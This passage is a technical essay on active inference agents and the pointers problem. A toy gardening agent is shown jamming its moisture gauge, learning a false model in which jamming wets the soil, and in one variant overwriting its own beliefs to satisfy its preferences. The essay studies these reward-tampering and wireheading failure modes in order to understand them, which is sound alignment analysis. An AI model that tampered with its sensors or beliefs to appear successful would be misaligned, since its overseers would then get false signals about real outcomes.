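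In the garden, suppose the designer keeps the 0.99 preference for a "wet" reading that originally made the agent jam the gauge, and adds wet soil with an intact gauge as the intended state. The agent is one step away from that state, so it has to reach it on the next step. Watering has a 20% chance of failing to do so, and jamming always fails. Watering therefore has the better total whenever $k$ is above about 1.2, and this method normally uses much larger values. The method also excludes jamming the gauge and then repairing it, because that doesn't follow a shortest path.

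However, the threshold discards a lot of information. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent treats a move that works 5% of the time and one that works 95% of the time as equally possible, so it may head for a state from which success is unlikely.

### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

The main experiments simulate a 2022 study in which living neurons in a dish learned to play a simple version of Pong. The simulated agent saw a 5 × 6 grid of pixels, each on or off, which became random whenever it missed the ball. It had no built-in preference for hitting the ball, but it learned that misses led to unpredictable observations, and it avoided misses because those observations were ambiguous. This avoidance comes from the same term that attracts the gardening agent to a jammed gauge, and it was enough to produce rallies of up to seven hits within about two minutes of simulated time.

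In a box measuring 8 × 4, the agent had further to move and less time to do it, and its rallies lasted between one and four hits. Friston and colleagues then specified the states in which the paddle hit the ball as intended states. The agent reached rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently by three minutes. Friston and colleagues report only about two minutes of play without intended states, so it is unclear how much that agent would have improved with more time.

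A maze experiment shows how **h** and **c** work together. The agent could sense only whether it was on a white or a black square, and it preferred white. After exploring for 256 steps, it received a target location as its intended state. When its preference for white was mild, with a probability of about 0.73, it took a shortcut across one black square. When the probability was about 0.98, it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares. In that case, the program had removed moves onto black squares from the possible moves before it searched backwards.

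The largest improvement came in a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent moves balls between pillars to match a target arrangement. Friston and colleagues gave 100 problems to two agents that each evaluated only their next move. The agent with preferences over outcomes solved problems that needed up to four moves, while the agent with an intended state solved all 100, including some that needed eight or more.

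The backward search probably explains the improvement, rather than the switch to a goal that refers to hidden states. The experiment changed both at once. In the Tower of Hanoi, the agent's observations show the position and colour of every ball, so a target observation identifies a single hidden state. A program could find that state and search backwards from it, even if the designer had specified the goal as an observation.

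Later work uses the idea in other settings. *From pixels to planning* (2024) uses a model learned from expert play to search backwards from rewarded events. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) adds a penalty based on each hidden state's distance from the intended one, and keeps a separate utility for observations.

### Precise beliefs about hidden states

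Friston and colleagues use the method to distinguish "sentient" behaviour, in which an agent plans using the sensory consequences of its actions, from "intentional" behaviour, in which it plans to reach a particular hidden state. They define both words narrowly and leave open whether either involves conscious experience. On their account, insects might be sentient but not intentional, and mammals might be both.

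They claim that intentional behaviour "can only manifest under precise beliefs about latent states". They say a baby or an unexplainable neural network could not act intentionally because it lacks a precise model of those states or any way to specify which one it intends.

This is true of their algorithm, which needs a definite destination and a clear division between possible and impossible moves. It doesn't follow that every agent needs such precision to pursue a hidden state. The gardening agent with a preference over states waters the soil even though it is only 80% confident of the result, and would still do so with a less reliable hose. Friston and colleagues reach their stronger conclusion because their definition of intentional behaviour includes the requirement for precision.

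"Precise" here also means confident, not necessarily correct. In the Pong experiment, the researchers gave the agent a fixed cycle of 40 hidden states with precise transitions between them, and it learned only which pixels each state produced. They could tell which states were hits because they had also programmed the game. An agent with an equally precise but mistaken model would plan just as efficiently, even if its intended state corresponded to nothing in the world.

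## The pointers problem and what a hidden state refers to

An intended state, like every state that $C_s$ covers, is only an entry in a model, so it can correspond to nothing in the world. AI alignment researchers call the general difficulty the *pointers problem*. The problem is how to make an agent's goal refer to the real things that someone's values are about, when those values depend on variables in that person's own model of the world. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) states it for a simple idealised agent.

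### Values over latent variables

The idealised agent stands in for a human. It has a causal model of the world, a network of variables $X$ with arrows from causes to effects, and a utility function $u$ over those variables. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid do(a)]$$

Here $do(a)$ means that the agent takes the action $a$, rather than learning that it happened. Most variables in $X$ are latent. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from light and sound. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

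Two intuitions about values are then in tension. People want the world to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that it is. But they express what they want in terms of their own models, and they had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. To say that someone's values are "actually satisfied", we need to know what the variables in that person's model refer to outside it, and the model doesn't specify this.

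Wentworth draws several consequences for an AI that tries to help such a person:

- The latent variables may match nothing in the AI's model or in the physical world. Someone may want ghosts to be happy.
- The person may never estimate them. People work out only the parts of their world model that a decision requires, so they can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about.
- The person's data may not determine them. If a customer pays to have a name engraved on a spacecraft and the engraver leaves it off, the customer may never find out, but would still mind.

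The person's model may also predict badly. An AI that adopts it will inherit its mistakes, but if the AI uses a better model instead, that model may not contain the variables that the person's utility function takes as inputs.

### Ranking worlds from pictures

Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures probably don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as an otherwise identical world without the genocide. If pictures from a few worlds include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that the person wants to keep mass killings out of the news.

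Like the gardener's gauge, the ranking is a reading that usually correlates with what the person cares about, and the AI has made that reading its goal. This can go wrong without any tampering if the AI favours worlds whose problems don't show up in pictures.

Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions is not much better. They would have to foresee everything the actions lead to, using an accurate model in which those actions make sense. A premodern thinker's model, for example, had no place for genetic engineering. Watching what the person does also leaves gaps, because behaviour depends on their estimates of the latent variables, not the true values, and it doesn't show how much they value things their choices never affect.

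Wentworth therefore asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do. Sometimes none do, but in other cases a correspondence is plausible. For example, "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree reveals something about others. An alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern.

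### When a valued thing turns out not to exist

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates five problems that people tend to run together:

- saying what a person would value with more knowledge and time to think
- directing an AI towards human values without first writing them all down
- inferring values from behaviour that many different values would explain
- applying values to a model that has different variables
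- keeping an AI from manipulating people into values that are easier to satisfy

Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about applying values to a model with different variables (an "ontology mismatch") and partly about what people would value if they could think further.

Demski uses depression as an example of a mismatch between people's model of the world and an AI's. People talk about depression as one hidden cause, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only grasp the simpler version, while an AI modelled the separate phenomena and had no variable for depression. The AI might be better able to help, but its model would not contain the thing people wanted it to remove. It shouldn't just convince them that depression has been cured, and it would do poorly if it used their cruder model. Wentworth suggests translating between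 the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that an AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one.

An AI that finds no ghosts could ignore preferences about them, so the example poses a problem only if other values depend on the ghosts. Demski imagines someone who justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep ancestral ghosts happy. If this person learns that there are no ghosts, they might keep the same values without the justification. They might drop everything they had justified by ghosts and keep only values like physical pleasure and beauty. Or they might keep some of the old values and discard others, perhaps by asking what they would have come to value anyway. An AI could predict which of these would happen, but the person may not trust their own first reaction, so the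 prediction doesn't settle what the AI should do.

One reader objected in the comments that this is contrived, because few of the things people value depend on a single variable that could vanish. Demski's broader worry is that hardly anything people value appears in a fundamental description of reality. Another reader answered that tables don't have to be fundamental for someone to want more of them, and that an AI could work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways those people would endorse, and use the adjusted concepts. Demski agreed, and said the problem is with designs that don't do this.

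Discrete active inference, as it stands, is one of those designs. $C_s$ is a list of numbers attached to states. If an engineer deletes a state after discovering it was a mistake, its share of the preference has to be redistributed among the remaining states, and the formula for G doesn't determine how.

### Having the concept and finding it

The best-known objection to Wentworth's post, also from the comments, is that it merges two different problems. A capable AI will understand English, so people can identify a variable in its model by describing it, but they still have to make the AI care about that variable. An alien might talk with humans until it understood happiness as well as they do, and still not care whether they were happy. Making the AI care is a very different problem from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts.

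Wentworth held that the existence of a matching concept would solve only part of the problem. Suppose someone trains an AI to maximise how often they press a button, and promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what they mean, yet deliver a design whose side effects they won't notice until after they have pressed the button. Even if a variable inside the AI matches what they mean, somebody has to find that variable or direct the training signal at it. On this account, the pointers problem is to specify what one means well enough to guide an AI. Getting the AI to follow the specification is a further problem.

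A later commenter thought language models had largely resolved the issue, because people can ask for the butter and get it. This is good evidence that the models contain something close to many human concepts, but it doesn't show which internal variable represents a given concept. It therefore supports the first half of the objection better than the second.

A discrete active inference agent separates the two halves of the problem unusually cleanly. Anyone who knows which hidden state stands for wet soil can make the agent pursue wet soil by setting a number in $C_s$, so the motivation half is almost solved. The remaining difficulty is knowing which state stands for wet soil, and whether a given state stands for anything at all.

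### Concept, index and condition

Neither Wentworth nor Demski discusses active inference, so applying the problem to $C_s$ goes beyond what they claim. An older paper, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), comes close to this case. It defines utility over the hidden states of a model with one output matrix and a transition matrix for each action, which are the same kinds of table as A and B. De Blanc asks what should happen to the utility function when the agent replaces its model.

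For a preference over hidden states to do what its designer meant, three things have to correspond:

- the designer's concept, such as wet soil with a working gauge
- an index in $C_s$, such as "state 1"
- a condition of the generative process, such as water in the real bed

The active inference literature usually discusses the second and third. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) writes $s$ for the state an agent infers and $s^*$ for the true state outside the agent, and notes that practical applications often assume the model closely resembles the process. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* describes each column of A and B as a learned approximation of how the environment behaves in the same state. This description assumes that the model and the environment share a list of states.

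The designer's concept and the model's state index can match even when no real condition corresponds to them. A designer who believes in ghosts could give a model the state "the ghosts are happy", with a column in A that predicts quiet nights when the ghosts are happy. The agent would do whatever B predicted would please the ghosts, and would take quiet nights as confirmation that it had succeeded. In the earlier case of the rusted gauge and the empty hose, the designer's concept did match a real condition, but the agent's belief about state 1 no longer tracked that condition.

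Not every item on Wentworth's list applies to a small discrete agent, which stores a probability for every hidden state and so always has an estimate for each preferred state. The worry about data still applies, and there is a short proof of it in this setting.

### Swapping two hidden states

Suppose the agent learns its tables from experience, and the designer writes $C_s$ separately. Let $\sigma$ swap two hidden states and leave the others alone, and rename the states throughout the model:

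$$A'(o\mid\sigma(s)) = A(o\mid s),\qquad B'(\sigma(s')\mid\sigma(s),a) = B(s'\mid s,a),\qquad D'(\sigma(s)) = D(s)$$

Two columns of A trade places, as do two entries of D and the matching rows and columns of each table in B. The probability of an observation sequence is a sum over every path of hidden states that could have produced it. Renaming the states only lists those paths in a different order, so for any sequence of actions

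$$\begin{aligned}
P'(o_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T-1}) &= \sum_{s_{1:T}} D'(\sigma(s_1))\prod_{\tau=1}^{T} A'(o_\tau\mid\sigma(s_\tau))\prod_{\tau=2}^{T} B'(\sigma(s_\tau)\mid\sigma(s_{\tau-1}),a_{\tau-1})\\
&= \sum_{s_{1:T}} D(s_1)\prod_{\tau=1}^{T} A(o_\tau\mid s_\tau)\prod_{\tau=2}^{T} B(s_\tau\mid s_{\tau-1},a_{\tau-1})\\
&= P(o_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T-1})
\end{aligned}$$

The result also holds for policies that react to observations. Under such a policy, action probabilities depend only on past observations and actions, so they multiply both sides by the same factor.

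With preferences over observations, every policy keeps its score. The predicted observations are the same, and each state takes its column of A with it, so the average ambiguity is the same too. With preferences over states, the risk becomes

$$D_{KL}[Q'(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_s(s)] = \sum_s Q(s\mid\pi)\ln\frac{Q(s\mid\pi)}{C_s(\sigma(s))}$$

Leaving $C_s$ unchanged therefore has the same effect as keeping the original model and swapping two of the preferences. In the garden, swapping states 1 and 4 gives the following.

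| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Wet soil, intact gauge | Dry soil, intact gauge | Wet soil, jammed gauge | Dry soil, jammed gauge |
| After the swap | Dry soil, jammed gauge | Dry soil, intact gauge | Wet soil, jammed gauge | Wet soil, intact gauge |
| Preference $C_s$ | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The scores for the two actions are then:

| Preference | Policy | G in the original model | G after the swap |
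|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for a "wet" reading | Water | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 0.99 for a "wet" reading | Jam | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $C_s$ as above | Water | 0.762 | 4.430 |
| $C_s$ as above | Jam | 4.605 | 0.020 |

The agent with preferences over states used to water the garden and now jams the gauge. It has made no mistake about the garden, and further observations can't reveal the problem because both models predict them equally well.

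If the designer swaps the entries of $C_s$ as well, the original scores return, so in a sense this is bookkeeping. A designer who writes all the tables by hand also fixes what each state number means. The problem arises when the designer writes the preference under one labelling and the agent applies it under another. The agent can't detect this mismatch from its data, because $C_s$ is not a prediction about the data.

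### How much the data can settle

Statisticians have long known about this ambiguity in hidden Markov models, which are like the agent's model but without actions. Critch (2012), in *Binary Hidden Markov Models and Varieties*, shows that with two hidden states, swapping their labels is the only ambiguity outside exceptional cases. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) extends this result to any finite number of states. Under its conditions, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines the model except for the state labels.

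*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models with actions. If a learned model explains a long enough run of data nearly as well as the true model, its tables are close to the true tables once the states are reordered in the same way in every table. The paper adds that matching the learned states to the rows of a supplied reward table is a separate task when those rows have fixed meanings. $C_s$ is a table of this kind.

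Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) face the same problem in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs*. Their agent knows the reward for each hidden state in advance but never sees the rewards it earns, so somebody has to match the states it infers to the reward table. They suggest using outside knowledge to do this. In finance, for example, if the states represent rising and falling markets, economic indicators can show which is which.

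Zhang and colleagues likewise propose matching states by a known signature, such as a distinctive pattern of sensor readings. The result depends heavily on the signature chosen. In the garden, if the designer looks for the state in which the gauge usually reads "wet", three of the four states qualify, and the two with a jammed gauge fit best.

The labels cause no problem if the agent observes its rewards while learning. Zhang and colleagues show that it then recovers the reward table, reordered in the same way as everything else it learns. But the reward is then another reading. Someone or something has to detect wet soil to deliver the reward, and the agent may learn to interfere with that detection too.

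These results also assume that the data are enough to distinguish the states. When there are more states than observations, as in the garden, Zhang and colleagues require every state to have its own distribution of observations. Wet and dry soil under a jammed gauge don't meet this requirement. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) construct two models that match in the probability they give each observation sequence but differ in how the agent moves between states that look alike.

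Suppose nothing ever frees a jammed gauge. In one model, watering wets the soil under the gauge, and in another, watering does nothing. The gauge always reads "wet" in both, so no amount of experience favours either model. The main advantage of preferences over states was that an agent that started with a jammed gauge would still water, because B predicted that watering would wet the soil. Here the agent can't learn that entry of B from its own data, so the designer has to supply it.

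### A stable referent and a suitable one

$C_o$ always refers to the sensor reading, however the agent revises its hidden states. Shaw and colleagues point out that the probabilities of observation sequences do not involve hidden states, and that an agent can estimate them by counting. If its reward is among the observations, it can plan from those probabilities alone. The sensor reading may still be the wrong referent. De Blanc finds goals defined on an agent's inputs unsatisfactory because builders care about what the agent does to its environment, and an input signal is only a proxy for that.

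Even when a preference has a stable referent, the agent's choices can still depend on its hidden states, because ambiguity depends on them. Suppose a model treats the gauge's errors as part of the hidden state, so that "wet soil, intact gauge" splits into one state that always reads "wet" and another that always reads "dry". Dry soil with an intact gauge splits in the same way, and B redraws the error at each step. The split changes neither what the preference refers to nor any predicted reading, so data couldn't distinguish the two models, but it reduces ambiguity to zero. With a preference of 0.9 for a "wet" reading, watering now scores 0.104 and jamming 0.105, so the agent waters. Before the split, watering scored 0.429 and jamming 0.105, so the agent jammed the gauge.

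$C_s$, by contrast, can refer to wet soil, which is what the designer wanted, but only if something other than the data ties the index to the soil. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes something similar for agents in general, defining utility over a learned model of the environment instead of over observations so that agents don't delude themselves. The designer writes specifications meant to match certain objects in whatever model the agent learns, and the approach works only if they pick out the right objects.

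What a trajectory preference refers to depends on whether it is defined over observations or hidden states. A preference for three "wet" readings in a row refers reliably to the gauge, so a gauge jammed on "wet" satisfies it. A preference for three steps in state 1 depends on what state 1 means, and so does an intended state. If the designer makes state 1 the intended state in the relabelled garden, the backward search leads to a jammed gauge.

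The preference for staying put is an exception. It gave 0.49 to being at A twice and 0.49 to being at B twice, so swapping A and B leaves it unchanged. It depends only on whether the two states are the same, which no relabelling can change. But it still requires the model's states to match the places the designer had in mind. If the agent's model splits A into two states, moving from one part of A to the other counts as leaving.

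## How learned and simplified models separate a preferred state from the world

A model with too few states can do more harm than one that represents a single place as two states. Suppose the gardening agent's designer assumed the gauge would always work, so the model has only the states "wet soil" and "dry soil" and omits the gauge's condition. The agent has the usual figures for the gauge and for watering, but must learn from experience what jamming the gauge does.

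### Learning that jamming waters the soil

After jamming the gauge, the agent sees a "wet" reading. Under its model, either the soil became wet or it is still dry and the gauge made one of its occasional errors. If the agent initially gives jamming an even chance of wetting the soil, Bayes' rule raises the probability of wet soil to 0.9.

Agents commonly learn B by counting inferred transitions. The agent adds 0.9 to its count for "jamming turned dry soil wet" and 0.1 to its count for "jamming left the soil dry". On the next attempt, it expects wet soil to be more likely before it sees the reading, so it is even more confident that a "wet" reading means wet soil. If both counts begin at 1, and every attempt begins with dry soil and a working gauge, the learned probability that jamming wets the soil is 0.63 after one attempt and 0.82 after five.

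It keeps rising towards 1. If $b$ is this entry of B, the model's probability of a "wet" reading after jamming is

$$0.9b + 0.1(1-b) = 0.1 + 0.8b$$

The agent only ever sees "wet" after jamming, so $b = 1$ fits its experience best. With $C_s$ = (wet 0.99, dry 0.01), the scores are then:

| Policy | Predicted probability of wet soil | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.8 | 0.429 | 0.325 | 0.754 |
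| Jam | 1 | 0.010 | 0.325 | 0.335 |

The agent jams the gauge. In the four-state model, a preference over hidden states prevented this. Here the state called "wet soil" has come to represent whatever makes the gauge read "wet", so there is no separate entry for a jammed gauge that the designer could give a lower preference.

Ambiguity is the same for both actions, so the agent chooses jamming over watering once $b$ passes 0.8, which happens on the fifth attempt. Lowering the preference for wet soil below about 0.92 makes the agent water again, but it still believes that jamming wets the soil. It waters only because the 80% chance of wet soil it predicts from watering is then closer to the target than certainty is.

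An agent that always took the best-scoring action would never learn any of this, because jamming's score of 1.94 before the first attempt is not the best. An agent that draws its policy from the softmax probabilities would jam about 23% of the time at the start. A novelty term like the one Waldeck uses would make the agent even more likely to try an unfamiliar action.

The data do contain evidence against the two-state model. Under that model, at least one reading in ten should be "dry", but a jammed gauge never gives a "dry" reading. After 44 "wet" readings in a row, the evidence favours the four-state model by about 100 to 1. The agent can use this evidence only if it compares its model with a larger one, since no value of $b$ can explain the missing "dry" readings. If the agent also learned A, it would explain them by concluding that the gauge is more reliable over wet soil than the designer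 thought. That would hide the evidence against its model and lower the ambiguity of jamming.

### Preferences in a learned state space

When observations are camera images, nobody can list all the states, so *deep active inference* replaces the tables with neural networks. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, usually a vector of numbers, and a transition network predicts the next latent state for each action. Many designs also have a decoder, which predicts an observation from a latent state.

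Training rewards these networks for explaining the data but doesn't require any particular number to represent the soil. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* states that there is no way to ensure the learned representation matches the external one, and that different agents are likely to organise their internal states differently. It also describes how a network can fail to represent a state that matters. If training measures error pixel by pixel, the model may ignore a small but important feature and use its capacity to represent the texture of a wall.

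The same survey lists the ways designers had specified preferences for such agents by 2022. They could give the agent a target observation, such as a goal image, or infer a preferred internal state from one. If they knew the model in advance, they could define preferred internal states directly. The most common method among the agents the survey cites was to borrow a reward function from reinforcement learning and treat the highest reward as the preferred observation. The agent could also learn its preferences from its own experience or from expert demonstrations.

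In all of these approaches except the direct definition of internal states, the designer supplies an image, a score or some examples instead of picking out a state and assigning it a number. The networks then determine which internal states correspond to what the designer supplied.

### One coordinate reserved for the goal

A 2018 agent by Kai Ueltzhöffer kept that direct control. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) reviews how it worked. The agent's task was the mountain car problem, as in the 2012 model. It observed the car's position and its own last action, and its latent state was a vector.

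Ueltzhöffer reserved the first number in the vector for the goal. The encoder always set it to the car's observed position, while the transition network always predicted the target position, with little uncertainty. Training minimised variational free energy, which includes the divergence between the two, and the agent could reduce that divergence only by driving to the target. The model used no expected free energy and had no separate C.

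Champion and colleagues note that the designer has to alter the model for every new environment, and that in some environments it is unclear what to write. In Pac-Man, for example, the player has to eat all the dots while avoiding the ghosts, but an agent that sees only the screen is not given any of their positions as numbers. They also point out that fixing part of the encoder's output probably makes the agent's beliefs less accurate.

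The reserved number has a clear referent because the encoder copies it from a sensor. But a preference over that number is then a preference over observations, even though the number is part of the latent state. If the position sensor jammed at the target value, the agent would detect no error to correct, wherever it actually was.

### Goals from images and examples

More recent agents mostly learn what to prefer from examples or compare predicted images with a goal image. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) uses the second approach with a real robot arm that moved coloured balls and a lid between a dish, a pot and a pan. The preference was a Gaussian distribution centred on the goal image. The robot succeeded in 70.7% of 164 trials, compared with 24.4% for a standard imitation method that received the same goals.

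Most of the failures occurred because the model wrongly predicted that an unsuitable action would produce the goal image. For instance, the robot would grasp nothing and then go through the motion of placing a ball in the right spot. In another case, the model predicted red balls on the dish and the pan when the scene contained only a single blue one. The training data had no example of the robot trying to take a ball from an empty pot, so the model had never learned that this does nothing. Unlike a jammed gauge, the camera would show such a failure afterwards.

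van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos (2024), in *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels*, put the preference on latent states but trained the world model first, because nobody can know how a network will arrange its latent space until it has done so. They then trained a second network on short episodes that ended with every object in its proper place. It learned rules such as "if there is a heart, squares belong in the top right, otherwise in the top left", and produced a desired latent state for whatever scene the agent was looking at.

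This removes the labelling problem as long as the two networks are used together. If the world model had arranged its variables in another order, it would have encoded the example goals in that order too. Retraining the world model alone could bring the problem back. The preference is also limited to features that the model represents. For example, an agent that has seen only grey objects can't learn a rule about changing their colour.

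The agent in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) needed only five episodes of expert demonstration. It predicts two sequences of latent states, one it expects and one it would prefer, and learns the preferred sequence from trajectories marked as successful, including its own. It loses reward whenever the expected sequence falls short of the preferred one.

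The mark is a reading, just as an observed reward is. If a program gives the mark whenever the gauge reads "wet", then states where the gauge is jammed on "wet" and the soil is dry become preferred, and the agent keeps gathering more such examples from its own experience.

Kwon and colleagues had no such mark, and the size of the error in their driving agent's preference depended on the input. The margin in favour of obstacles was 24.6 nats with small colour images, 2.3 with sharper ones and 68.1 when the model also received depth information. A preference fitted to latent states depends on the geometry the network learns, and here depth information made that geometry worse for representing the preference, although it might have been expected to help with obstacles.

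### Mixed variables

A learned variable may not correspond to a real one. For discrete models, enough data can determine everything except the order of the state labels, but learned vectors leave more room for error. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that, without identifiability, even infinite data and computation can't guarantee that a representation reflects the truth. According to *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), the success of learned models in planning shows that they are useful but does not establish that their states are identified.

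Some of the clearest results concern joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which predict the next latent vector without reconstructing the observation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a version that pushes its latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Under certain assumptions, including that the true variables are Gaussian, the learned vector $\hat z$ is a linear transformation of the true one:

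$$\hat z = Mz$$

If the true variables also have equal spread and are uncorrelated, then $MM^\top$ must be the identity matrix, so $M$ can only rotate or reflect. Distances between states stay the same, so any cost that depends only on distance carries over from the true variables to the learned ones.

A preference about one variable does not carry over. Give the garden two continuous variables, soil moisture $m$ and upward bias in the gauge $j$, and suppose the network learns them rotated by 45 degrees:

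$$\hat z_1 = \frac{m+j}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{m-j}{\sqrt 2}$$

The designer wants $m = 2$ and $j = 0$, which gives $\hat z_1 = 1.41$. Dry soil and a gauge bias of 2 give the same value, so a preference for $\hat z_1$ alone doesn't distinguish watering from tampering. A preference for being near the complete goal state does distinguish them, because the tampered state is 2.83 units away from it in either set of coordinates. The designer still has to supply a goal state in which the soil is wet and the gauge works.

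Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, connect this kind of cost to active inference. If $C_s$ is a Gaussian distribution centred on a goal $\hat z^*$, its logarithm is

$$\ln C_s(\hat z) = -\frac{\|\hat z - \hat z^*\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

so moving closer to the goal increases pragmatic value. They prove that the match is exact when training succeeds in giving the latent vectors equal Gaussian spread, and they checked the algebraic core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Some other ways of training JEPAs leave an error because they stretch some directions more than others. The theorem relates a distance to a preference, but both are inside the model. For the link from the model to the world, Arnez and Gomez-Villa rely on the LeJEPA result.

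*DSReg* (2026) argues that recovering the hidden variables only up to a rotation is not enough for many uses. A controller that moves one object, or a monitor that watches one factor, needs a variable that represents only that object or factor. The paper aims to recover such individual variables without a decoder. *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses an earlier result that individual variables can be recovered under two main conditions: each variable must depend on only a few others, and observations must reveal the full hidden state. The learned variables then match the true ones, except possibly in their order and individual scales.

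That scale can run backwards, so a preference for high values of the right variable could mean a preference for dry soil. Someone still has to compare the variable with the garden. The gardener's single gauge also fails the second condition, because a jammed gauge gives no information about the soil.

An agent that pursues its own goals can fail to collect the data that these results depend on. The LeJEPA paper tested its method on a simulated robot called Reacher. The method identified the true variables when the training data covered the robot's possible states evenly, but failed on data from a goal-directed policy because that policy kept to a small region of the state space.

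Champion and colleagues saw another kind of narrowing in an agent meant to sort shapes into the corners of an image. The version that minimised expected free energy appeared to settle on the action "down", and its model was confident only about the effects of that action. They attribute this to the information term, which, as they had implemented it, rewarded agreement between what the agent predicted and what it then inferred. Repeating one action was an easy way to increase that agreement. The version that simply maximised reward solved the task.

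### Beliefs with a value of their own

So far, every preference has concerned something the agent has beliefs about. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) extends C to the beliefs themselves to explain why people resist evidence. A politician who changes position may lose allies, and a comforting belief is pleasant whether or not it is true. On their account, resisting evidence can be reasonable when changing one's mind would have such consequences.

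After an observation $o$, their agent chooses the belief $q$ that maximises

$$U[q,o] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln P(o\mid s)\big] - \lambda\,D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,P(s)]$$

The first term measures how much the agent likes holding the belief, the second measures how well the belief explains the observation, and the third penalizes moving away from the previous belief $P(s)$. When $U$ is constant and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the agent follows Bayes' rule. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, the agent stops updating its belief.

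The experiments use the simplest kind of $U$, in which the agent gains in proportion to the probability it gives a favoured state. If $u(s)$ is the value of being certain of state $s$, the best belief is

$$q(s) \propto P(s)\,P(o\mid s)^{\alpha/\lambda}\,e^{u(s)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the gardener has watered the soil, so its probability of wet soil is 0.8, and an intact gauge then reads "dry". Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.31. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, the probability falls only to 0.55 if believing in wet soil has a value of 1, and rises to 0.90 if it has a value of 3. Whenever $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$, the formula is Bayes' rule applied to a prior that the designer has multiplied by $e^{u(s)/\lambda}$. This repeats the mistake of writing the gardener's goal into its initial belief, but here the designer does it deliberately.

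Hyland and Albarracin also let the agent choose between evidence that supported its preferred belief but required a large change of mind, and evidence that contradicted that belief but required only a small change. The agent chose the supporting evidence when $\lambda$ was low and the contradictory evidence when $\lambda$ was above a threshold, because the smaller change carried a smaller penalty. In another simulation, two agents began with the same belief and saw the same evidence but wanted opposite conclusions. Their final beliefs were far apart when $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ was low, and moved closer together as either increased.

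These results resemble confirmation bias and polarisation, but the simulations are simple, contain no data from people, and don't include the full cycle of perception and action, which is left for future work. For a designer, the important assumption is that the agent has preferences over its observations and beliefs but not over external states. These preferences don't refer to anything in the outside world, so they can't refer to the wrong thing there.

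### Present forecasts and later beliefs

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes active inference as optimising a function of beliefs about hidden states, whereas conventional methods maximise a value attached to the states themselves. If an ordinary agent with a preference over hidden states scores its beliefs, perhaps it could also do well by corrupting them.

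Choosing evidence carefully won't achieve this if the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the readings it predicts, its later belief is always equal to its present forecast:

$$\sum_o Q(o\mid\pi)\,Q(s\mid o,\pi) = Q(s\mid\pi)$$

After watering, the gardener will assign wet soil a probability of 0.97 if the gauge reads "wet" and 0.31 if it reads "dry". The average of these, weighted by how often the gardener expects each reading, is 0.8, the same probability it assigned before reading the gauge.

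To gain, the agent would need an action that interferes with the updating itself. We can add such an action, "overwrite", to the four-state model. It leaves the soil dry and the gauge intact but replaces the agent's stored belief with $C_s$. If the agent knows this, it can score its options by comparing $C_s$ either with its present forecast of the garden or with the belief it will hold afterwards.

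| Action | G scored by the present forecast | G scored by the later belief |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.762 | 1.010 |
| Jam | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| Overwrite | 4.930 | 0.322 |

The standard formula uses the agent's current forecast, in which overwriting its beliefs leaves the soil dry, so an ordinary agent waters. An agent that scored the beliefs it would later hold would overwrite them, because the new belief would match $C_s$ exactly and have zero risk.

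Scoring by later beliefs makes watering look worse too, even though its updates are honest. For an agent that follows Bayes' rule,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,C_s(s)]\big] = D_{KL}[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_s(s)] + \text{information gain}$$

Information gain, usually a benefit, has become a cost. Watering is worse by 0.248 nats because the agent may find out that it failed.

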